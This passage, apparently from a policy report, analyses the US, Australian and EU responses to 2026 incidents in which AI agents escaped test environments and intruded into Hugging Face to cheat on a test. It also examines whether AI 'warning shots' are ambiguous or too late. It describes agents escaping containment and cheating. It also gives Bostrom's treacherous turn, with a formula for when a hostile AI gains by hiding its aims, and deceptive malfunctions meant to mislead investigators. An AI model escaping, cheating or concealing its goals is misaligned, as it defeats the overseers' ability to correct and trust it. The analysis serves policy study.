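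These figures are weak evidence of alarm about AI agents. In August, after the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres and had them explain any opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives the main reasons:

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
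| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the third concern has much to do with how AI behaves, and people could distrust the industry without having heard of Hugging Face. But views on AI and data centres are linked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose data centres near their homes. Opposition to a local data centre may have made some people more receptive to warnings about agents, or those warnings may have made them more opposed to the data centre.

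Local anger about data centres led to more binding rules than the intrusions did. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit construction, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban in Ohio. Before the election, the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, had promised to stop issuing permits for data centres, although a year earlier he had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development". An advocacy group found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and Abbott lost. The anger came from a lasting grievance rather than an accident. Many people shared it, could see who was responsible, and lived in places where officials could already refuse a permit.

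### Plans for the next Congress

The federal bill with the best prospects is the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

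The draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven less controversial bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached a full House vote, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the kill-switch bill.

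The main dispute about the FRONTIER Act is over state law. As introduced, the Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a three-year ban on such state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Technology companies prefer one national standard.

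On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version. It would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that the new version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not yet published the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

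A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, but companies would then still face the fifty sets of rules they hoped a federal law would replace. That gives them less reason to support the bill and to press the president to sign it.

The main obstacle to legislation is the need for the president's signature. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, but a bill still needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, as The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026) points out. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

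Some Republicans have joined the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members that launched on 19 November and cited the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions as a reason for its work. The caucus plans to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members after each serious incident, according to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). Adding Moran, one of its three co-chairs, makes eight of the 31 Republicans needed for a veto override, assuming that all eight would defy the president.

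Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to establish guardrails soon after they take over. A select committee would bring work on AI into one place, but existing committees would lose influence. Semafor reported that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against the idea. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not taken a position.

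More than 50 advocacy groups joined this contest within days of the election. In a letter to the party's leaders, they asked for committee chairs who favour binding rules, oppose overriding strong state laws and refuse money from industry-backed campaign funds (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). Policy entrepreneurs are expected to press their demands in this way when a policy window opens. Another group, the Leadership Now Project, published a plan that includes a proposal to let the government halt the deployment of models that risk catastrophe.

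The new majority can investigate without the president's consent. Its committees expect to have the power to subpoena witnesses, so an executive who declines an invitation, as Altman did, could be ordered to appear. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that members have promised. The intrusions would compete for the committees' attention with many other subjects, including data centres, surveillance, Elon Musk's companies and a spy scandal at Nvidia.

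### What the intrusions changed

Several of these steps would probably have happened without the intrusions. The table lists the main federal steps. The last column is a judgement based on dates and stated reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Place on the scale | Did the intrusions cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | White House announces "Gold Eagle", a centre for coordinating on security flaws that AI finds | Voluntary commitment | No. It came before Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
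| 21 July | Warner's bill on testing models | Proposed testing, with voluntary reporting | Unclear |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed order to halt | At least its timing |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Proposed disclosure duty, with audits | No. The draft dates from June |
| September | Sanders's bill to pause development | Proposed order to halt | Partly, along with insiders' warnings |
| 10 September | Hawley's investigation | Inquiry | Yes, along with insiders' warnings |
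| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Partly. Talks on standards were under way |
| 30 September | Senate hearing | Inquiry | Yes |
| 30 September | Official confirms the FTC investigation | Inquiry | Apparently not |
| 19 November | House caucus | None | Largely |
| 19 November | Outline of the revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed disclosure duty, with audits | Partly, along with the election |

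The intrusions clearly led to inquiries and a caucus, none of which restricts a developer. Their effect on legislation is less clear. The revised FRONTIER Act includes more incident reporting, which fits what happened in July. But its largest change, protecting stricter state laws, came two weeks after an election gave Trahan's party the majority, so the election may explain that change instead.

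The White House was also moving towards more oversight before it knew that OpenAI was responsible for the attack. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a body to vet models, similar to the financial industry's self-regulator.

The binding state laws are older too. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, dates from September 2025. The two other California laws that Trahan's office said her original draft would affect, on training data and watermarks, date from 2024. New York's governor signed a frontier law in December 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Illinois legislature had passed its own frontier law before the House draft came out in June. These laws show that some American states would impose duties on frontier developers without a dramatic incident.

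The intrusions were a poor match for the dangers legislators had imagined. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether it applied to OpenAI's agents.

### A faster response to a spy scandal

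The federal government could still act quickly that autumn when the danger involved China. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week after that it put Megaspeed and six other Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell them.

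As with the June order against Anthropic, the Commerce Department used existing powers and cited national security as the justification. Officials could also draw on the department's months-long investigation of Megaspeed in 2025. The restrictions mainly affected foreign companies, and the administration continued to protect Nvidia. After Huang resigned, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did.

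The scandal also took attention away from AI agents. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. There was no comparable agreement to attach the FRONTIER Act to it.

### Australia and the European Union

An OpenAI agent entered a government system in Australia, and the prime minister condemned the intrusion within a day of the news. A parliamentary inquiry questioned executives of OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Bot Mutiny and HeadTopics reported that the government would make developers disclose incidents and meet safety standards, and that it was considering changes to criminal law. These plans would bind developers only once they became law, but they went further than anything the White House supported.

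Australia had less to lose by acting because it has no frontier developer. Its prime minister can also usually count on a majority in the lower house, whereas a US president can veto a bill. But Australia depends on access to foreign models, and a developer could decide that the market was too small to justify meeting strict conditions.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The intrusions did not create these powers, since their timetable had been in the law since 2024. The Commission's requests for information count as inquiries on the scale, but a developer that ignores a formal request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU.

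It is uncertain how far the AI Act applies to a developer's internal work. The Act exempts research and testing of models not yet on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the unreleased prototype. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the agents and had been on general sale for two days.

### Divided politics or too little harm

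The American record fits Kingdon's multiple streams framework fairly well. Members of both parties recognised a problem, and even OpenAI called the attack a warning. Proposals ranged from audits to a halt, and at least one had been in preparation before the attack. Political support was missing, because the president and the Speaker opposed new rules and could block them. Many voters were hostile to the industry, but this did not help before the election, and they then voted mostly on other issues.

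However, the framework is easy to fit to a failure, because when no law follows an event, we can always find something wrong with one of the streams. The framework's explanation would be more convincing if we could rule out others. A simple one is that the intrusions did too little harm. OpenAI's agents obtained some private code and health statistics, but nobody died, the companies involved repaired their systems, and most people noticed no difference in their lives. On this view, the politicians who did nothing judged correctly that voters would not punish them.

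The lack of physical harm may partly explain the government's response. Ohm's proposal and California's reporting law both reserve their strictest treatment for cases in which someone is hurt, so even people who want regulation give great weight to physical harm. The survey on data centres suggests that ordinary voters had other worries. But lack of harm can't be the whole explanation, because the government took Anthropic's models off the market in June over a weakness that had harmed nobody. The president could have treated the July attack as a security emergency too, but chose not to.

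The two explanations are also connected, because harm can change the politics. The Fukushima accident did this in Germany by frightening the governing parties' own supporters. An AI accident that killed people in Republican districts would put Trump and Johnson in a different position from last September's. The 2026 record contains no such accident, so we can't tell from it whether their opposition would have survived one.

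Congress might also have failed to act for reasons unrelated to AI agents. It has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little about it. A bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly, although both parties support it and its advocates can point to many victims, which suggests that harm alone is not enough to make Congress act.

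It may be too early to tell. By 2 December, 144 days had passed since the attack began. Germany's nuclear phase-out law took 148 days after the Fukushima accident, which was unusually fast. The Oil Pollution Act took almost seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

The new Congress offers a partial test of whether Republican control of the House or the lack of harm was the main obstacle to the FRONTIER Act. If it was Republican control, a revised bill should pass at least one chamber in 2027 without any worse incident, even if Trump then vetoes it. If it was the lack of harm, Democratic leaders will probably put health care and the Nvidia investigation ahead of the bill until an agent hurts someone.

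## Whether warning shots are too ambiguous to guide a response

Divided politics and a lack of physical harm both help explain why Congress passed no law after the AI intrusions of 2026. Congress may also have failed to act because legislators could not tell from the intrusions what to do. People who accepted the same facts about OpenAI's agents drew quite different conclusions. Several writers on AI safety had argued years earlier that people would disagree in this way about almost any warning.

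### Warnings need an audience that understands them

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People who already worried about AI took the threats seriously. Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch, and many others found them funny and shared them as memes.

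Gwern thinks the term "warning shot" is itself the problem. People call an incident that does serious harm a disaster, so a warning shot has by definition hurt nobody. The system will usually be too weak to do damage, and its attempt will look clumsy. Gwern compares it to a small child who threatens to kill an adult. We laugh because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but we have no such assurance about AI models. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot therefore hasn't said what would convince them.

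This describes Sydney well, but it depends on a narrow definition of "warning shot". Other writers use the term for events that kill thousands of people, which nobody would find funny. The circularity also disappears if people say beforehand which observation would change their minds. Gwern doubts that they will, and the near-miss experiments somewhat support this doubt, since people tended to find a harmless outcome reassuring.

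Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. They have to recognise at once that it confirms the danger, and it has to suggest something they can do. ChatGPT was such a warning for Elmore, who had firm ideas about what computers could not do with language. After seeing it hold a conversation, she left her job in another field to campaign.

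Elmore imagines an AI system that runs life-support machines and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decides they would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers offer whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on a different explanation or stopped following the story, and the country may end up arguing about end-of-life care.

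Germany's reaction to Fukushima supports Elmore only in part. Forty years of campaigning had taught Germans what a meltdown might mean. But the voters who changed their minds most were Christian Democrats, who had heard the anti-nuclear arguments for decades and mostly rejected them. People may not need to accept an interpretation of an event beforehand, as long as they already know it.

### COVID-19 as a failed warning

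*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) uses the response to COVID-19 to test the hope that governments will act after an AI warning shot. Soares had advised people worried about AI to practice by pushing for better policy on biological risks after the pandemic. His main example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more harmful to study them. Governments often funded this work and were still doing so in 2022, even though the pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and few people besides the researchers had a stake in the work. Soares concluded that governments were much less likely to restrain AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it and whose dangers are harder to picture.

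His readers replied that COVID-19 is only one case. Governments acted forcefully after the September 11 attacks, fixed the Y2K computer bug before it did much damage, and set up programmes to secure Soviet nuclear weapons and track asteroids. One reader pointed out that activists often expect significant reforms to take six to ten years, which would make 2022 too early to judge. A defender of Soares answered that advanced AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a plan that relies on governments needs evidence that they can do better than they ever have. That may be true of solving the whole problem, but a licensing law or a temporary halt would require less of them.

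The record on gain-of-function research is also more mixed than Soares's argument suggests. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of this research after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, influenza and smallpox samples, though nobody fell ill. It lifted the pause in 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight, and a pause at home until new rules were ready. A few near misses with an obvious cause led to a pause within months, but a similar response to the Covid-19 pandemic took five years.

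One likely reason is that nobody has established where COVID-19 came from. Many scientists think people caught it from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect it came from a laboratory in the same city. American intelligence agencies have disagreed, mostly with low confidence. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that China had not supplied the information needed to rule out a laboratory accident.

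COVID-19 was a warning about laboratory research only if the virus came from a laboratory rather than from animals. If it did, governments ignored a huge warning for years. The Trump administration restricted gain-of-function research after publicly adopting the laboratory explanation, although the virus's origin was still disputed. COVID-19 is therefore weak evidence that governments ignore clear warnings, and better evidence that they respond slowly while people dispute the cause.

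### The case that a large disaster would be clear enough

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer lc (2022) argued in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* that COVID-19 is the wrong comparison for an AI disaster, because when people die of a disease there are only dull institutional failures to blame. The accident at Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone, but campaigners could blame an industry for it, and they won rules that, in lc's view, made new American reactors unaffordable. Large technology companies are already unpopular. If the media could blame one of them for millions of deaths, lc expects a near shutdown of AI research and a response like the one to September 11, with powerful new agencies and many mistakes.

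The post exaggerates the effect of Three Mile Island, since utilities had cut back their orders for reactors before the accident. Its argument about blame is stronger, but it depends on people agreeing who was responsible. One of lc's readers imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with some experts blaming an AI system that hacked the controls and others blaming human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later in this scenario, the case against AI is fairly convincing, but the story is no longer news and nobody knows which AI it was. But lc expects a company to have openly sold the agents that cause a disaster, so everyone would know whom to blame.

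In a similar debate, another optimist considered a catastrophe that immediately killed a million or more people in or near rich countries and that everyone attributed to AI. The optimist put the chance that nearly all dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month at over 75 percent, and the chance that it would stop for at least a year at over 50 percent.

For lc to be right, a disaster must kill many people, have a culprit the public can name, and lead to rules that cover the companies doing the dangerous work. The sceptics are right only if early warnings are small or confusing, or if the problem is so hard that even a strong response will not solve it. Both could be right, since governments might clamp down after a catastrophe with an obvious cause but misread everything that came before it. lc agreed with a critic that a warning shot would probably not make governments handle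 the underlying problem well.

### Rival readings of the attack on Hugging Face

People disagreed about what the July 2026 attack showed, even though it had a named culprit and a detailed public record. Many security specialists thought it showed that the test was badly built. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) quotes the security researcher Martin Boone, who blamed human error and said that an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet.

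In *When the agent escapes*, an article for Indian businesses, Dandotia also calls the attack a containment failure, partly because companies can design against such failures. He recommends giving agents few permissions, recording everything they do and requiring human approval for risky actions. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called the attack a wake-up call. According to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*, he concluded that other companies should strengthen their cyber defences.

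Other experts worried more about what the agents were trying to do. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Agents will be much more capable in six months, she said, and if they have the same motivations, they will look just as hard for weaknesses. Cotra wants rules enforced on every developer.

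Experts disagreed even on whether to call the agent "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, who rejected the word because the agent had pursued the task OpenAI gave it and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended.

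Some politicians, including Trump and Senator Gary Peters, worried that restraint would help China. This is mainly an argument about the downsides of responding, but its supporters could cite the attack too, since Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate it.

| What people took the attack to show | What else must be true | Likely response | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
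| Poor security | Developers can improve isolation as fast as models get better at escaping | Better test environments, records and permissions | Agents escape again after repairs |
| Loss of control | More capable models will have similar motivations | Limits on training, or binding rules for all developers | Changes in training end the behaviour, even in stronger models |
| A need to stay ahead of China | China will not slow down, and its lead would be more dangerous | Fewer restrictions and more spending on defence | China accepts limits that others can check |

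These readings can all be partly true, and the dispute is mainly about remedies. Weak isolation let the agents out, their motivations explain why they attacked, and neither fact shows what China would do.

Later events are some evidence against the view that better security is enough. In July, agents got out again a day after OpenAI resumed its tests with repairs in place, and in September another agent got around internet restrictions. Boone could still reply that OpenAI should have cut the internet connection altogether.

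### How a warning can produce the wrong response

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, thinks a frightening event might make people more afraid without improving their understanding of AI. The strictest rules might then fall on the most careful developers and let reckless ones take the lead. Governments might also decide AI is so powerful that they should invest more in it or take over the leading projects. Bensinger adds that policy can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, so a large random change will usually make things worse. One reader objected that a warning is not random, because it contains specific information. That seems right, but the information helps only if the people in charge understand it.

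Badly drafted rules could do lasting damage. One of lc's readers feared that Congress might accidentally ban useful approaches to AI safety, and that once their work was legal, researchers would stop asking whether it was right.

The Iraq War shows how an event can strengthen people whose plan has little to do with it. George W. Bush had criticised nation-building when he ran for president, and no faction dominated his administration's foreign policy before September 11. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to use American power against hostile regimes, while Secretary of State Colin Powell was more cautious. The Project for the New American Century, a think tank, had been calling for regime change in Iraq since the late 1990s. Iraq had no part in the September 11 attacks, but the attacks made hostile states and weapons of mass destruction seem much more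 threatening, which helped the faction that had long warned about both.

The evidence about Iraq's weapons was also ambiguous. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and had obstructed inspectors, probably in part to keep his neighbours afraid of him. American intelligence agencies had underestimated his weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and had failed to prevent September 11, so they may have overcorrected. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no active programme to make such weapons.

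An AI disaster could likewise strengthen a faction with the right general outlook but the wrong plan. If terrorists used a model to design a pathogen, the attack might bring to power officials who mainly fear that AI will escape human control. They might adopt drastic measures that do little about pathogens. Those measures could still be wise, but the attack would not be evidence for them.

The occupation of Iraq went badly even though the State Department had run a large planning exercise, the Future of Iraq Project. The Pentagon was in charge of the occupation and largely ignored the results. Advocates of AI regulation who have a proposal ready may also see it ignored if a different faction wins the argument. The war later became a liability for many politicians who had supported it, and a failed response to an AI disaster could similarly discredit regulation.

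### When fear of disaster does not slow the race

Even if everyone understood a warning correctly, developers might race on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* derives this result from a game in which two players decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). V is the value of AGI, I is the leader's investment, and π is the probability that the system is safe. If it is not safe, both players lose D. S is the share of the value that goes to the follower. The payoffs are:

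Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player is indifferent between leading and following when the payoffs are equal. Since (1 − π)D appears in both, it cancels out, which leaves the race threshold:

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Above this value, each player would rather deploy than let the other go first. But the leader only expects to gain overall above the break-even value:

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

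The paper calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose that I = 1, S = 0, π = 0.9 and D = 100. The players race once V exceeds 1.1, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 12.2. If a warning shot persuades them that D is 200, the break-even value rises to 23.3, but the race threshold stays at 1.1.

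Two of the paper's proofs contain minor errors. One subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when calculating the gap. The other gives a condition for the gap to exist that does not follow from the equations. When S is below one half, the correct condition is D > SI / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)], which any positive D satisfies if S = 0. The main result still holds after both corrections.

It is much more sensitive to what happens when a player waits. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys anyway, with the same risk of disaster, so waiting prevents nothing. Suppose instead that the rival also waits with probability q, and that both then get zero. With S = 0, the race threshold becomes:

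V = [I + q(1 − π)D] / π

D now cancels out only if q = 0. In the example, a 20 percent chance that the rival waits raises the threshold from 1.1 to 3.3, and then doubling D raises it to 5.6. A warning shot could therefore slow the race by convincing each player that the other is frightened too.

The paper cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of moving first. According to the paper, that study describes the choice before a race begins, whereas the paper's own model assumes that the rival is already accelerating. OpenAI's pauses in training and calls by several AI company heads to slow down suggest that q is above zero even during a race. But the pauses were short, and no company seemed about to win everything.

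The assumption of equal losses fits human extinction better than it fits most warning shots. Losses that fall only on the leader do not cancel out. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI faced a lawsuit and a Senate investigation that its competitors did not.

The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is also uncertain. Competitors have often matched a new model within months, so S is probably well above zero for current products, though AGI might be different. As S approaches one half, the race threshold rises without limit, and neither player gains by going first.

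One extension of the model makes a warning shot actively harmful. If a player believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, the race threshold with S = 0 becomes:

V = [I − D(π_own − π_rival)] / π_own

Suppose π_own is 0.9 and π_rival is 0.895. The threshold is about 0.6 when D is 100 and zero when D is 200. So believing that one's own system is half a percentage point safer is enough to make greater danger a reason to hurry. The argument for staying ahead of China has the same form.

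The paper's remedies include liability for the leader alone. A regulator would make developers hand over collateral before deployment and keep it if they deployed without a safety certificate. The collateral would have to equal 2D to make a player as cautious as would be best for both. According to the paper, nobody could afford this for a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still help. A government could impose such a rule on the companies in its own country. But the players in the model are states, so the United States and China would have to agree to it by treaty.

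### What makes a warning clearer

People can reduce ambiguity by saying in advance what they would conclude from an event. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes the standard that a model must subvert security measures in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. The attack on Hugging Face met this standard only in part. The agents knowingly broke into another company's systems, but they did so to cheat on a test. Anyone who had adopted the standard could say where the attack fell short, without inventing a new standard afterwards.

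Vague predictions help much less. Elmore recalls that people in AI safety used to agree that deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, would be a reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment appeared to show something like it, they argued about whether it counted. A useful statement would name the observation, the conditions and the action that should follow. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working out how to respond to such events. For example, a legislature could decide now that a developer whose agent enters an outside system must suspend similar tests until independent investigators have reported.

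Independent investigation can rule out some interpretations. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Woodward could reasonably say that the agent had done what OpenAI asked and cheated. Five weeks later, the investigators reported that the agents already had the answers and had acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. This makes it harder to argue that the agents were simply following instructions. But Sabin reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

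Repeated events of the same type can resolve more uncertainty than one dramatic event can. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that agents will keep escaping however well developers isolate them, and that an escape after repairs is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. One such escape should raise your estimate to 25 percent, and three should raise it to 75 percent.

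However, the escapes have to be independent of each other and test the same claim. Three escapes through one faulty service would be little more evidence than one, and a mixture of intrusions, market crashes and biased hiring tools would let each side cite whichever example suited it. The intrusions disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026 are similar enough to compare, but outsiders could do so only if the companies recorded them in the same way and released the transcripts.

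## Whether warning shots come too late

Collecting enough similar incidents to settle what they mean could take years that governments may not have. Some writers, for different reasons, expect a clear warning to come only when it is too late to act on it. A dangerous AI system might hide its aims until it could win, people might never agree that the time to act had come, or AI might begin to improve too fast for any legislature to keep up.

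### Systems that bide their time

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an imagined future with many early warnings. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone kills civilians. Investigators blame poor judgement by the AI. Some people call for regulation, while others want smarter systems that would make fewer mistakes, and the industry builds them. Accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox and release it because it behaves well, but once released it turns against them.

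Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to succeed. In his story, the early accidents are real warnings, but people respond by making AI more intelligent, which brings the larger danger closer.

A simple comparison shows why a system with hostile aims might wait. Let p₁ be its chance of succeeding if it acts now, and p₂ its chance if it waits until it is stronger. Let s be the chance that it will still exist by then, with the same aims. It does better by acting now only if

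p₁ > s × p₂

Suppose an AI system has a 5 percent chance of success if it acts now and a 60 percent chance if it acts later, but only a 50 percent chance of lasting until then. Waiting gives it a 30 percent chance of success, so it waits, and nobody gets a warning. A warning comes only if the system misjudges its chances or doesn't expect to last.

Bostrom also describes variations that would be harder to catch. A system might not care about its own survival if it expected its developers to give its successor similar goals. It could then malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigated would draw the wrong conclusion and trust the successor more.

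A system might also have nothing to hide at first. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Engineers who tested the weaker version for hidden hostility would find none, because it would have the same goal but would not yet have thought of the electrodes.

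A safe system would behave well, and so would a dangerous one that was waiting to act. A model's good behaviour therefore neither refutes nor supports Bostrom's argument. The argument also assumes that a system has fairly stable goals and can plan far ahead, which is uncertain for current models.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. When two actors in the room pretended not to care, only 10 percent of students responded. Students looked to one another to see whether there was an emergency, while each tried to look calm.

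A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door. Everyone hears it and knows that the others have too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. According to the essay, there will be no such signal for artificial general intelligence, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists. Even leading experts can badly misjudge how far away a technology is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

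The essay is mainly about when researchers should start working on AI safety. Governments, unlike researchers, often act on events that provide little evidence of danger at home, as Germany did after Fukushima. Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires the public and policymakers to learn of it at the same time, and a fire alarm works largely because everyone hears it at once. An AI accident could therefore free politicians to act even if it were poor evidence about advanced AI, but it would not make them agree on what to do.

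The events of 2026 fit the essay fairly well in this respect. By September, the heads of several AI companies had endorsed slowing down, and members of Congress from both parties had called the intrusions warning shots. People could say such things in public without looking foolish, but the disagreement continued, as the essay had predicted.

The essay also proposes a "law of continued failure", under which a country that has failed massively and obviously will not suddenly become competent after the next shock. American drug regulation is a counterexample, because Congress responded competently just after failing badly. In 1937 a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, without testing its safety, and the law did not require a test. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress had failed to pass a reform bill since 1933,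 but within nine months of the deaths it required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

### Progress that outruns legislation

Even a competent legislature needs time to respond to a warning shot. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. Better systems would make a larger and faster research workforce, which would produce still better systems, and years of progress might take months or less. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are among the paper's many co-authors, so people inside the companies take the possibility seriously.

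The outcome depends largely on the returns to research effort, r, which measures how fast the automated workforce grows relative to how fast improvements become harder to find. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and speeds up if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

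Several constraints could hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, some tasks may be hard to automate, and large training runs can take three months or more. The estimates of r also come from limited data. Chan and colleagues also say productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would start an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

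Companies use their newest research systems internally before anyone else sees them, so the acceleration could begin without outsiders noticing. Some defences would also stay slow, no matter how fast research became. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

### What has to happen in time

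Whether a warning comes too late depends on when it happens and on how long each step after it takes. A warning can lead to useful coercive action only if

event date + detection + attribution + decision + implementation < point of no return

The policy lag consists of four delays, some of which can overlap. Detection is the time until someone notices the event, and attribution is the time until people accept which system and developer caused it. Decision is the time a government needs to adopt a binding measure, and implementation is the time until the measure takes effect.

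Nobody knows when the point of no return would be, and it differs from one danger to another. MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the concept as one researchers still have to work out. If thieves copy a dangerous model, the theft may already be the point of no return, because a government can't recall a file that other people hold.

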